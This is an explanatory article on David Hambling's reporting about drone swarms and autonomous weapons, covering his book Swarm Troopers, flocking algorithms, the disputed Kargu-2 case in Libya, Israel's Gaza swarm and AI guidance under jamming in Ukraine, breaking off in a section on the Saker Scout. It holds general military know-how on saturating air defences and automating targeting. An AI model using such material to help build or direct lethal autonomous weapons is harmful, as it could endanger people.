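# David Hambling on drone swarms and autonomous weapons

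## Swarm Troopers (2015) and the case for small, cheap drones

David Hambling is a freelance technology journalist in London who has covered military drones for more than two decades. He has a physics degree from Bristol University and, according to his biography at National Security Journal, writes for publications including *Aviation Week*, *Forbes*, *The Economist*, *New Scientist*, *Popular Mechanics* and *WIRED*. His first book, *Weapons Grade* (2005), traced everyday technology such as the microwave oven and satellite navigation back to military research. His second, *Swarm Troopers: How Small Drones Will Conquer the World* (December 2015), covers the military use of consumer technology. In it, he argues that the consumer electronics industry now makes drone parts better and more cheaply than the arms industry can, and that small drones will overturn the military balance as a result.

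A drone here is an uncrewed aircraft that flies under remote control or under its own software. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that one person can direct them all. Drones that fly at the same time without coordinating are not a swarm. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, since a person may choose every target, and a single drone can be one.

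### Dearer aircraft, cheaper electronics

The book's argument begins with the price of military aircraft. In 1984 Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive and former Under Secretary of the US Army, published a set of half-joking laws of procurement. According to the sixteenth, the cost of military aircraft rises exponentially with each new generation. Augustine extended the trend to 2054, when the whole US defence budget would buy only one aircraft.

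Hambling tested the law on American fighters, and Isegoria's blog post *The cost of each new generation of military aircraft rises exponentially* (2024) gives his figures in a long extract from the book. In 2014 dollars, a P-51 Mustang of the Second World War cost $655,000, an F-100 of the 1950s $6 million, an F-4 Phantom of the 1960s $18 million and the F-15 that followed it $45 million. The price rose almost seventyfold in about thirty years, doubling every five. The US Air Force tried to escape the trend with the F-16, a light, cheap companion to the F-15, but kept adding capabilities until it cost more than the Phantom. The price of the Navy's F-18 rose from a planned $5 million to around $29 million.

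The trend has slowed since. The F-35, at well over $100 million, costs perhaps two or three times as much as an F-15 did some forty years earlier. But Hambling's argument requires only that fighter jets keep getting more expensive while small drones get cheaper, even if the rise isn't exponential.

In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A drone is simply a smartphone with wings* (2023), Hambling compares military electronics with consumer products such as the smartphone. He supposes that military electronics start out four times as powerful as their civilian equivalents, and that each new generation doubles performance. A civilian generation takes two years, while a military one takes six because of testing, certification and slow decisions. After twelve years, the civilian product has doubled six times and is 64 times as powerful as it was, while the military product has doubled twice and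 is four times as powerful as it was. The civilian product is then four times as powerful as the military one. Hambling describes a small drone as a smartphone with wings, "and the wings are the cheap part", because it needs much the same camera, processor, radio and satellite navigation as a phone.

The prices given for small drones vary widely. According to another extract on Isegoria, the Pentagon owned about ten thousand drones in 2015, nine thousand of them small craft that a soldier launches by hand. One of these, the Raven, cost around $34,000, largely because of its thermal camera. Drone Wars' *Book Review* (2017) cites a cheaper example from Hambling's *Swarm Troopers* (2015), a military-grade drone that the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, had built for $2,000. The publisher's summary of the book describes drones built for $1,000 each "by anybody, not just governments".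 That figure, still a forecast in 2015, was half the price of the MITRE drone and about a thirtieth of what the US Army was paying for a Raven.

In an interview in 2020 Hambling drew the comparison more starkly. He put the Reaper, the large armed drone that the US Air Force flies, at $20–30 million, and a consumer drone from the Chinese company DJI at a few hundred dollars. At $500 apiece, one Reaper would pay for 40,000 to 60,000 consumer drones, so his "tens of thousands" is right. (The book has a lower price for the Reaper, $14 million, which would still buy 28,000.)

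The price comparison ignores what the aircraft can do, however. A Reaper can circle over a target area for 40 hours, while a consumer quadcopter stays up for 20 to 30 minutes and has a range of a few kilometres. The price of one Reaper would buy about 600 to 900 Ravens, which is still a large number but far fewer than 40,000 consumer drones. The comparison also leaves out pilots. Under ordinary remote control, 40,000 drones need 40,000 people to fly them, so the price advantage is of limited use without software that lets one person direct many drones.

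### How a swarm flies

The basic method comes from computer animation. In 1986 Craig Reynolds, an American programmer, wrote a simulation of flocking birds, which he named "boids". As he recalls in Ingenia's *Engineering swarm robotics*, a flock seemed too complicated from the outside and much less so from the position of one bird. Each simulated bird attends only to its near neighbours and makes small corrections to its speed and heading under three rules:

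- Separation: if a neighbour is too close, steer gently away from it.
- Alignment: steer in roughly the same direction as the neighbours.
- Cohesion: at the edge of the group, steer in towards the others.

If a bird on the left edge swerves to miss a tower, the birds beside it turn to match its new heading, and their neighbours do the same. The turn spreads through the flock even though no bird sees the whole flock or receives an order. Separation prevents collisions during the turn, and cohesion closes the gaps afterwards. The flock has no leader, so it carries on if some of its members drop out. Reynolds found the three rules sufficient but hard to balance, since the model had about ten settings and changing one upset the others.

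Hambling described the same principle in *Change in the air*, a 2018 briefing paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The drones fly themselves, keeping their own spacing and direction, and a single operator controls the group as if it were one aircraft. DSIAC's *Drone Swarms Will Change the Face of Modern Warfare* (2016) quotes Stephen Crampton, head of the British company Swarm Systems, whose test is whether the remaining drones can change their behaviour on their own to complete the mission after a loss.

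Hambling has not always defined "swarm" so strictly. His 2018 paper counts light shows of up to 2,018 drones among the record swarms. By 2020 he said that light shows are not real swarms, because a central controller sends every drone its orders. The stricter definition suits his argument better, since a group that depends on one controller fails when an enemy cuts the link.

Flocking is also only part of what a military swarm needs. The three rules keep aircraft together but do not find a target or decide which drone should go where. Hambling himself said that difficulties arise when an operator wants part of the swarm to break off and do something else. Real drones also blow one another off course, and their radio signals interfere with one another. This interference led people to dismiss swarm tactics for years, although RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm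 Vision* credits newer software with easing the problem.

### Why air defences would fail, and what would follow

Hambling's final argument is that existing defences cannot handle large numbers of drones. His best evidence is a 2012 study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, described in a passage of the book that Isegoria quotes. The researchers simulated an attack by simple drones on a destroyer with the Aegis system, which links the ship's radars, guns and missile launchers. They ran the simulation five hundred times and concluded that if eight drones approached at once, four could be expected to hit the ship.

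A defence can destroy only so many attackers in the time between detecting them and being hit. If the limit is four, then four of eight attackers get through, or sixteen of twenty. The drones only have to arrive together; they don't need to be a swarm in the strict sense. However, the result comes from one simulation of one type of ship, and the limit rises whenever the defender finds a cheaper or faster way to shoot.

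From these steps Hambling drew a long list of forecasts. Some appear in the launch announcement that Vigilance Security Magazine carried, others in the publisher's summaries and in reviews:

- Small drones will eclipse large ones such as the Predator and Reaper.
- The price of a military-grade drone will fall from tens of thousands of dollars to thousands or less, within reach of people outside governments.
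- One operator will control large numbers of drones through swarm software.
- Solar power, other ways of harvesting energy, and the ability to perch like a bird will stretch missions to days or weeks, and eventually let small drones "fly forever".
- Small munitions will make these drones deadly to people, vehicles and buildings.
- Swarms will swamp air-defence missiles and overrun aircraft carriers. Jamming (radio interference that cuts a drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation) and lasers will have little effect, and only another swarm is likely to stop a swarm.
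- Swarms in the air will act as a "flying minefield" for crewed aircraft, and small drones will make such aircraft obsolete.
- China, or groups such as the Islamic State, may field swarms before Western forces do.

The claim about obsolete aircraft comes from a later blurb for *Swarm Troopers*. Hambling was more careful under his own name, writing in his 2018 paper that drones "will not directly replace" crewed combat aircraft but would steadily augment them and take over many of their functions. On endurance, he could by then point to AtlantikSolar, a 6 kg experimental Swiss aircraft that ran on sunlight by day and batteries by night and could in principle stay up indefinitely. It was not a weapon, however, and the quadcopters that armed groups were using still had to land within half an hour.

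### What reviewers accepted and doubted

Reviewers mostly accepted the economics. The reviewer for Drone Wars, a British group critical of armed drones, found the smartphone argument convincing and thought it should worry anyone buying F-35s or new submarines, but left open whether the predictions would become real military capabilities in the near term. The sharper complaint was that *Swarm Troopers*, despite its gloomy outlook, had almost nothing on controlling the weapons it described, just one short paragraph on the possibility of outlawing them.

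An American reader, in a blog post titled *Review: “Swarm Troopers” by David Hambling*, praised the sourcing but found the argument one-sided. The reviewer thought that the military was either foolishly ignoring the threat or not telling Hambling about its solutions. Hambling replied in the comments that a programme on the scale of the F-35 is hard to stop once it is under way, and that he did not believe anyone was hiding a "silver bullet" against swarms. He said that the armed forces were working on a range of countermeasures, but left open whether these would arrive in time. This was a more modest claim than the launch announcement's, which was that almost all existing countermeasures failed. Defenders have not closed the gap since. *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can’t cope*, published in The Strategist, argues that simultaneous attacks from several directions still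 easily overwhelm guns, and that drones that hunt other drones are the most promising defence.

In *'Swarm Troopers' by David Hambling*, a review for the Indian newspaper *The Tribune*, Akshat Upadhyay credited Hambling with foreseeing how affordable it would become to put a grenade on a target, as Ukrainian forces were then doing. Upadhyay also drew out the argument that military bureaucracies prefer equipment they already understand, so the pioneers tend to be smaller states or looser organisations, such as Azerbaijan, Ukraine and the Islamic State. Upadhyay considered it unsettled whether drones could decide a war by themselves. The book's forecast of large numbers of drones has held up well. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues from the Ukrainian experience that cheap drones have changed the character of war through their mass. This was the easier half of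 the forecast, however, because mass requires cheap drones and plenty of pilots, but not necessarily swarms.

### The same power for insurgents and terrorists

Hambling meant "by anybody" as a warning. In the launch announcement he said that drones put "previously-unavailable power" into the hands of North Korea and the Islamic State, and that it might be only a few years before someone in the Middle East launched drones at the centre of London. He also worried that governments might start military operations more lightly when they had no pilots to lose. There was no drone attack on London from the Middle East in the ten years after the book, but closer to the battlefield his warning proved correct much sooner.

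The Islamic State first used consumer drones to scout and to direct mortar fire. By 2017, during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, its fighters were dropping grenades from them. Hambling wrote in his 2018 paper that although the United States controlled the air over the city, it found the drones hard to shoot down because they flew only a few hundred feet up. Iraq's Federal Police copied the tactic. This was close to what Hambling had predicted, except that the attacks were ended by radio jamming, one of the defences dismissed in the launch announcement. He later wrote that jamming works well against ordinary commercial drones but much less well against military ones with sturdier radio links.

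In January 2018, thirteen home-made drones attacked Russian forces in Syria, mainly targeting the Khmeimim air base. Russia said it had shot down or jammed all thirteen and suffered no casualties. *Calm Before the Swarm* (Wu, 2018) dates the attack to 5 January 2017, but the year must be a mistake, since the news reports Hambling cites are from the second week of January 2018.

Hambling calls this a "mass attack", which fits the evidence better than Wu's description of it as the first recorded drone swarm attack. Satellite navigation guided the drones to their target, and neither account shows that they coordinated with one another in flight. Hambling thought the attack was important because the drones were worth only a few thousand dollars each, while damage to a single parked aircraft would have been worth many times what the attackers spent. According to the Russian account, the drones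 did not damage any aircraft.

Hamas used drones more effectively in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. FLYING's *Deadly Siege Marks Hamas' Effective Use of Combat Drone Swarm* describes videos, analysed by the security firm DroneSec, of drones striking a tank, a communications tower and a machine-gun turret on the border fence. The article's opening mentions thousands of drones, but the figures it gives are 35 one-way attack drones and more than 2,200 rockets. In the headline, "swarm" again means several drones at once.

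Western and Middle Eastern officials said that Iran had given Hamas technical help with its rockets and drones, while Iran denied responsibility for the attack. Similarly, the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed to have developed an attack drone that a UN panel judged more likely to be an Iranian import. Anybody can buy a quadcopter, but larger drone forces have tended to have state support. This fits the view in *Swarming Drones*, a chapter in an academic handbook, that swarms need a strong industrial base.

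A sceptic can reply that terrorists have never needed drones. A truck driven into a crowd in Nice in July 2016 killed 86 people, far more than any drone attack described here. Gunmen on foot and in vehicles did most of the killing on 7 October. Michael Armstrong, who studies military operations at Brock University in Canada, told FLYING that Hamas had too few fixed-wing drones for them to be more than a nuisance, and that without the element of surprise, drone-dropped explosives would cause few casualties compared with rockets. Rifles and trucks are also easy to get and need little preparation, whereas a group developing a swarm has to spend months on testing and purchases that an intelligence service may notice.

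Part of the answer is that the death toll doesn't measure what the drones were for. On 7 October they helped to disable the surveillance and weapons along a border that Israel had spent $1 billion fortifying, and the gunmen came through it. Audrey Kurth Cronin of Carnegie Mellon University told the same magazine that Israel would easily have won a contest of drone against drone, but what mattered was how accessible the technology was and how well Hamas combined it with attacks by land and sea. Drones can also cross a border that stops a truck, and the people who launch them can survive to attack again.

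Hambling also said in 2020 that if each drone can kill one person, ten thousand can kill ten thousand, which is why some analysts want to class large swarms as weapons of mass destruction. This is true only if every drone finds a victim and none fails. It also requires a working swarm, and the only insurgents in his 2018 paper who claimed to have used one were the Houthis, whose opponents denied it.

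## Libya and Gaza: two reported firsts in 2021

People chose the targets for Islamic State and Hamas drones. In 2021 Hambling wrote two reports for *New Scientist* on drones whose software might have done part of that work. The first, at the end of May, was about small Turkish drones that may have attacked people in Libya without an operator's control. The second, about a month later, was about Israeli drones that had searched for targets in Gaza as a swarm. Both stories spread worldwide, and some later writers claimed far more than the evidence supported.

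### What the UN Panel wrote about Libya

In April 2019 forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked the capital, Tripoli. Turkey supported the UN-recognised Government of National Accord with warships, air defences, armed drones and military advisers. On 27 March 2020 the government announced an offensive, and by early June it had pushed Haftar's forces away from the city.

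The story about autonomous drones comes from two paragraphs in the UN's 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya*, dated 8 March 2021. The Panel wrote that large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys. (A loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it and explodes.) The Panel said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "fire, forget and find". A fire-and-forget missile needs no guidance after launch because somebody has already picked its target. "Find" means that the weapon also looks for the target itself.

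Because the wording uses "or", a reader can't tell which weapon attacked whom, and the large armed drones had remote pilots. "Remotely engaged" also fits a piloted weapon better than one acting alone. A weapon that doesn't require a data link may still have one, with an operator watching. However, "programmed to attack" suggests that somebody had set the drones up to work offline, not just that they could.

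The Panel also did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The words "significant casualties" in the next paragraph refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which are vehicles carrying guns and missiles. The Panel added that these suffered losses even when their crews used cameras instead of radar. James Vincent of The Verge misread the line as describing Haftar's forces in general, in an otherwise careful analysis that Rešlová reprinted in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook. The same misreading may explain why Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that the UN experts implied that soldiers had probably died.

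Even the date of the attack is uncertain. News reports placed it in March 2020, but 27 March is only the day the government announced its offensive. The Panel recorded in its list of arms deliveries that it identified the Kargu-2 on 27 May. The Independent, citing the same experts, reported that the drone may have been in operation since January.

Some of these gaps exist because the Panel was investigating breaches of the UN arms embargo. It needed to show that Turkey had supplied the weapon, and how the weapon was then used mattered much less. The Panel gave the Kargu-2 a one-page infographic. For its account of the fighting as a whole, it cited confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two think-tank publications, its own analysis and social media, but it gave no separate source for how the drones were programmed.

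### Having an autonomous mode and using it

The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter that one soldier can carry. In November 2020, before the controversy, sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020) carried a description of the Kargu from STM, its Turkish manufacturer. STM advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against still or moving targets. Its examples of targets, which Vincent quoted, included vehicles and people. According to The Independent, STM also said that the software classifies objects to select and attack targets, and that 20 of the drones can work together.

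In manual use, an operator watches the drone's video and orders the dive. In an autonomous attack, software on the drone would compare the camera image with the kinds of object it was trained to recognise, and a match would trigger the dive without a signal from anyone. A brochure or demonstration can show at most that the autonomous mode exists, not that anyone used it in Libya.

Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drones and unconventional weapons, did much to draw attention to the UN report. He wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case. He told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" autonomous use. But he said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether the drone had attacked people autonomously, "but we know the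 weapon can". He considered it an open question whether even one operator had chosen to use the autonomous mode against people.

Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, was more sceptical. He agreed that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but saw no firm evidence that it had. He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were in use in the same fighting, so it would be hard to attribute any particular casualty to one weapon. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* argues that the drones could probably tell people from cars and buildings but could not set priorities or apply the laws of war, and that the people who programmed the mission kept a form of control. It concludes that the drones were "probably not quite killer robots", but not quite dumb weapons either.

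People also disputed whether an autonomous attack would have been new. In the 1980s, Israel developed the Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals. It can wait over an area for up to nine hours and then dive on any air-defence radar that switches on. No human picks the target, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the definition used here. The Panel's list of arms deliveries includes a Harpy that it identified in Libya on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before the date it gave for the Kargu-2. If there was a first in Libya, it was the use of software that picks out people by their appearance. Kallenborn thought this difference was important because a child doesn't carry a powerful radar, but image software might mistake a child for a soldier.

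STM denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any point before the strike, according to The EurAsian Times. An undated company brochure, STM's *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, describes only the navigation as autonomous and the strike as "fully performed by the operator". This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 description. STM may have changed the drone or only its description of it. It had a commercial reason to stress autonomy to buyers and, after the UN report, a political reason to play it down.

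İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the claim. He argued in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, so an attack without that order was impossible. His argument concerns Turkish soldiers, but the Panel did not specify who operated the Kargu-2s, and the troops on the offensive were Libyan forces with Turkish advisers.

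Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, thought the debate about a first death missed the point. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argued that a commander can lawfully use such a weapon offline if it operates only where civilians are unlikely to be. He considered the attack the Panel described, on retreating soldiers, a harder case. The law forbids attacks on people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Software might recognise a dropped rifle, but it could miss a soldier who is unconscious or too badly hurt to let go of a weapon.

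### From "may have" to "killed"

Hambling reported in *New Scientist* that drones "may have" attacked people autonomously for the first time. UNIDIR credits him and Kallenborn with breaking the story. Other outlets picked it up within days, and some were inconsistent in their caution. Axios had "may" in its headline but opened by stating that a drone "that can select and engage targets on its own" had attacked soldiers. Most readers would take this to mean that the drone had selected the soldiers, although the quoted words describe only what it could do.

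Two American public radio stations ran the same NPR story under different headlines. Connecticut Public (2021) kept the word "suggests" in its headline, while WRVO (2021) dropped it. The text of both versions explains that the UN report does not explicitly state that the weapon killed anyone, but a reader who saw only WRVO's headline would not have known this.

Military Africa (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 "hunted down and killed one of Haftar's soldiers" by diving on him and exploding as he retreated. The Panel described no such soldier or death. By 2022 the trade site Army Recognition was saying the UN had reported that the drone found and attacked Haftar's forces "without command". The UN declined to comment to *The New York Times*, according to the newspaper's report in the AI Incident Database.

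### The Israeli swarm

The evidence from Gaza is better in one respect, because the Israeli army talked about the drones it flew. During its 11-day war with Hamas in May 2021, Israel kept its ground troops out of Gaza. Hambling reported in *New Scientist* that Israel had used an AI-guided drone swarm, possibly the first in combat.

Much of this was already public. Tamir Eshel had described the unit in Defense Update, an Israeli defence magazine, on 13 June, judging by the link in Daily Alert's digest of the article. The Israeli army had converted a mortar company in its paratrooper brigade into what it called a seek-and-destroy company, with drones from the Israeli manufacturer Elbit Systems. Eshel wrote that the company flew more than 30 missions and destroyed dozens of hidden targets several kilometres beyond the border. He dated its first deployment to 6 May, four days before the war is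 usually said to have started.

The company's commander, whom the army identified only as Major "Mem", gave the Israeli news site Walla a similar account. In a *Times of Israel* article reprinted by UAS Vision, he mentioned more than 30 sorties after a year of preparation. He called the Gaza operation a trial run for a war with Hezbollah, a stronger opponent in Lebanon.

The drones mainly searched for targets. According to *The Times of Israel*, small groups of quadcopters flew over southern Gaza, each watching its own patch of ground. When one detected a rocket or mortar launch, other aircraft or ground units attacked the source. Mem also said the swarms collected intelligence and "assisted other drones to carry out attacks". Elbit's Thor, one of the models Eshel described, can stay up for 75 minutes and fly up to 10 km from its operator, which suits this kind of search. A command system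 called Torch 750 combined the drones' pictures with intercepted communications and other intelligence, and flagged anomalies that might be hidden fighters or launchers.

Eshel's article doesn't clearly separate finding targets from striking them. It says "drone swarms" located the enemy, designated targets, assessed them at the company's command post, struck the ones selected and checked the damage, all within minutes. But people work at a command post, and Eshel explains elsewhere that the army had given company commanders the authority to order and approve attacks. Previously, a request could take hours to go up the chain of command, so some of the speed came from letting a more junior officer decide. Eshel doesn't describe how closely that officer checked a target in the few minutes available, or whether the approval was ever a formality.

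Kallenborn was more certain about Gaza than about Libya. In the Defense One article *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone*, he called the Israeli drones a true swarm and a world first, though small and unsophisticated. The drones coordinated their searches, while mortars and ground-launched missiles struck the targets. He found "no indication the swarm made autonomous decisions on who to kill", and thought a ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the swarm.

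Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, was not sure that Israel's use of a swarm in Gaza was a first. He told *The Times of Israel* that it was a significant milestone, but that one could say only that it was "one of the first times that Israel, officially, is acknowledging it". Any earlier use kept secret would not have been counted. Inbar also defined a swarm loosely, as several aircraft flying together on one mission, which includes light shows. By that definition Gaza was not the first, because thirteen drones had attacked Russian forces in Syria together in 2018. The claim is more plausible if a swarm means drones that coordinate with one another, but Israel disclosed little about how the coordination worked, and an operator can assign each drone an area before take-off without the drones communicating.

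The retellings again went beyond the evidence. Fox News kept Hambling's "may be the first time" but reported that Israel had used AI "to identify and strike targets". Dunhill (2021), in *First "AI War"*, conflated the swarm with the Israeli army's separate boast of having fought the first AI war, which also covered the use of supercomputers to sift intelligence. The most extreme version, a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database titled *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021), describes "fully autonomous" swarms that picked and attacked targets without human intervention and caused numerous deaths. Nothing that Mem or Eshel disclosed supports this. The Jerusalem Post was more careful, noting that Israel had kept much of the technology secret and that the drones had flown in airspace Israel fully controlled, apparently with little electronic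 interference.

### What outsiders can check

Investigators can often identify a weapon from wreckage or photographs and trace it to its supplier. This evidence was enough for the Panel to rule that Turkey had broken the embargo, but it cannot show whether a drone was operating autonomously. As Kallenborn told The Verge, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". To find out, an investigator would need the operator's testimony or the drone's stored data. The Panel complained that Turkey had not answered its questions about arms supplies, or had not answered them in detail, so it was unlikely to get either.

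In Gaza, the people with the records did give an account, and it is good evidence that the unit existed and that its drones helped find targets. The figures for missions and targets are harder to rely on because they come only from the Israeli side, and both the army and Elbit benefited from a success story.

A claim to be first is even weaker, because someone may have kept an earlier case secret. *New Scientist* evidently did not regard the Libyan case as settled, since it reported another first in June 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records that report, whose source was a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry describing a test from two years earlier.

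## Jamming and AI in Ukraine's drone war, 2022–2026

The Israeli drones over Gaza faced little electronic interference. In Ukraine, where Russia began a full-scale invasion in February 2022, each side jams the other's drones, so both had a reason to automate part of the pilot's work. Hambling covered their attempts to do this in *Forbes*. His boldest report, in October 2023, was that a Ukrainian drone had attacked Russian forces without human oversight.

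### Why jamming leads to autonomy

One of the most common weapons of the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small attack drone that its pilot steers by live video from its camera. It normally needs two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video. Both weaken as the drone flies away from the pilot, and trees, buildings and hills can block them when it dives. Meanwhile, the drone gets closer to any jammer protecting the target. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 km from it, the jamming arrives a hundred times stronger than the pilot's commands. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose contact with the drone just before impact, when steering matters most.

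Software can take over different amounts of the pilot's work:

- Terminal guidance steers the drone through the last part of its flight to a target that a person has chosen. The pilot marks the target on the video while the link still works. The software then finds the same object in each new image and corrects the drone's course towards it, even if the link fails.
- Target recognition proposes targets from the camera image, and a person decides whether to attack.
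- An autonomous weapon can use the same recognition software, but attacks without anyone's approval.

A small change can turn a system that proposes targets into one that attacks them. Burt (2023), in *It's time to stop the drift towards 'Killer Robots'*, pointed out that a technical upgrade can remove the need for human approval. Militaries also have a reason to make that change, because terminal guidance still needs one pilot per drone and is useless if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target.

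Armies can also deal with jamming without autonomy. A fibre-optic drone sends its video through a thin cable that it unreels behind it, so it has no radio link to jam. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), both armies turned to these drones when they had trouble with AI guidance in 2024 and early 2025. Another option is to accept the losses. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, argued in Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* that both sides would rather buy many cheap drones and count on some getting through.

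### The 80% hit rate

In March 2025 Hambling reported in *Forbes* on how well AI guidance worked in small Ukrainian drones. According to Euromaidan Press' summary, he wrote that FPV drones were destroying about twice as much enemy equipment as all other weapons together, although jamming brought down at least half of them before they reached a target. Developers claimed that drones with AI hit their targets 80% of the time, more often than human pilots did.

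Hambling contrasted this claim with the experience of "Michael", who commands the Typhoon drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard. Michael's unit had tried the technology "a couple of times", with results that were "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only to targets that stood out clearly from their background, and locking on was especially difficult in summer. Michael said a skilled pilot with good, properly configured equipment could also reach 80%. He expected the software to be most useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

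The report listed other weaknesses. To keep costs down, developers used computers priced at around $100, and most FPV drones had low-resolution cameras. The software had trouble following soldiers in woodland and could not aim for a weak spot such as the thin armour at the back of a tank's turret. Oleksii Babenko, head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy Drone, admitted that machine vision was developing more slowly than the company had expected. Hambling still saw a use for the drones in ambushes, as a kind of "long-range anti-tank mine". He concluded that in 18 months they had gone from laboratory experiments to "viable if limited weapons".

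The meaning of the 80% figure depends on which drones the developers counted. Suppose pilots launch 100 drones and jamming brings down 50 before anyone can lock on to a target. If 80% of the remaining 50 hit, that is 40 hits, or 40% of all launches. If the developers counted every launch, their claim is much stronger, because the software must have enabled hits by many drones that jamming would otherwise have stopped.

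A hit also doesn't always destroy the target, particularly if the drone can't aim for a specific part of a tank. A person picks the target in terminal guidance, and a drone that accurately follows the wrong vehicle still scores a hit, so the 80% figure doesn't measure whether software could pick a target safely by itself.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a similar figure. It puts the success rate at around 10–20% for drones without autonomous navigation and 70–80% for drones with it, so one or two drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine. The comparison makes this more informative than a bare 80%. But CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom were selling the technology, and it noted that Ukrainian forces expected these drones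 to strike within a "reasonable radius" and not at an exact point.

The low starting figure also helps to reconcile the developers' account with Michael's. A skilled pilot may match the software, but most pilots evidently fell well short of 80%. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, so the main benefit may be that less experienced pilots hit their targets more often.

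Estimates of the range also differ, which matters because the pilot has to mark the target before the link fails. CSIS gives an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres, and that quadcopters often failed to get close enough to use the software. Terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances. The cheap cameras that Hambling mentioned may explain much of the difference.

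Few drones had any of this software at first. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reported that terminal guidance had become fairly standard on Ukrainian FPV drones by October 2025. Hambling had been right to call it a viable weapon, but Michael's doubts also held up. In January 2026, Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, still described AI drones as brittle and often less precise than a skilled pilot.

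### The Lancet's missing box

Russia also advertised its Lancet-3 loitering munition as able to find and attack targets autonomously. The Lancet-3 has a warhead of about 3 kg and a more powerful computer than the Ukrainian drones had, but in early February 2024 Pettyjohn described its autonomous targeting as unverified.

From the autumn of 2023, recordings of Lancet operators' screens that Russians posted online often showed a box that followed the target, with the words "target locked". On 14 February 2024, Hambling wrote in *Forbes* that both had been missing from the videos for about two weeks. He called it "the obvious conclusion" that Russia had introduced the software too early and then withdrawn it.

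The inference was reasonable but far from obvious. Two weeks is short, and Russia chooses which videos to publish. A video also can't show whether the software was steering the Lancet or only highlighting the target for its operator. Even the results shown in the videos are unreliable. RUSI's *Spiking The Guns* (2024) quotes an artillery officer whose gun had been "destroyed" several times online but was "alive and well".

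Three specialists told Breaking Defense that Hambling was probably right: Pettyjohn, Sam Bendett of the think tank CNA, and Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory. But Bendett had been one of Hambling's sources, and Kott doubted that independent confirmation could exist. The best direct evidence of a fault is a video from late January 2024 in which a Lancet locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War described this video, but it also cited Hambling's article, so its account does not independently confirm his.

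In March 2025 Hambling revised his assessment in light of new evidence, writing that the Lancet's problems "now seem to have been solved" and that operators used the lock-on function in about a third of attacks. But locking on to a target that the operator has picked is terminal guidance, so it doesn't support the advertised claim that the Lancet finds targets for itself.

The evidence of autonomy was weaker still for another Russian loitering munition, the KYB-BLA. Burt wrote in 2023 that public knowledge of its autonomy came from its manufacturer's claims, which were "almost certainly exaggerated", and that nothing indicated whether the ones used in Ukraine had flown in an autonomous mode.

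### The Saker Scout

On 17 October 2023, Hambling reported on a weapon that, according to its maker, had gone beyond terminal guidance. The report was headlined "Ukraine's AI Drones Seek And Attack Russian Forces Without Human Oversight" and is listed in the references of Weber's *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (2023).

The drone was the Saker Scout, a quadcopter that can carry 3 kg of explosives, enough to destroy a heavy tank, about 12 km. Its manufacturer, Saker, started in 2021 planning to sell affordable AI to small businesses for tasks such as protecting crops, and turned to military work after the invasion. According to DroneXL (2023), which summarised Hambling's article, the software recognised 64 kinds of military object, including tanks and personnel carriers. It could also navigate by landmarks when jamming blocked satellite navigation.

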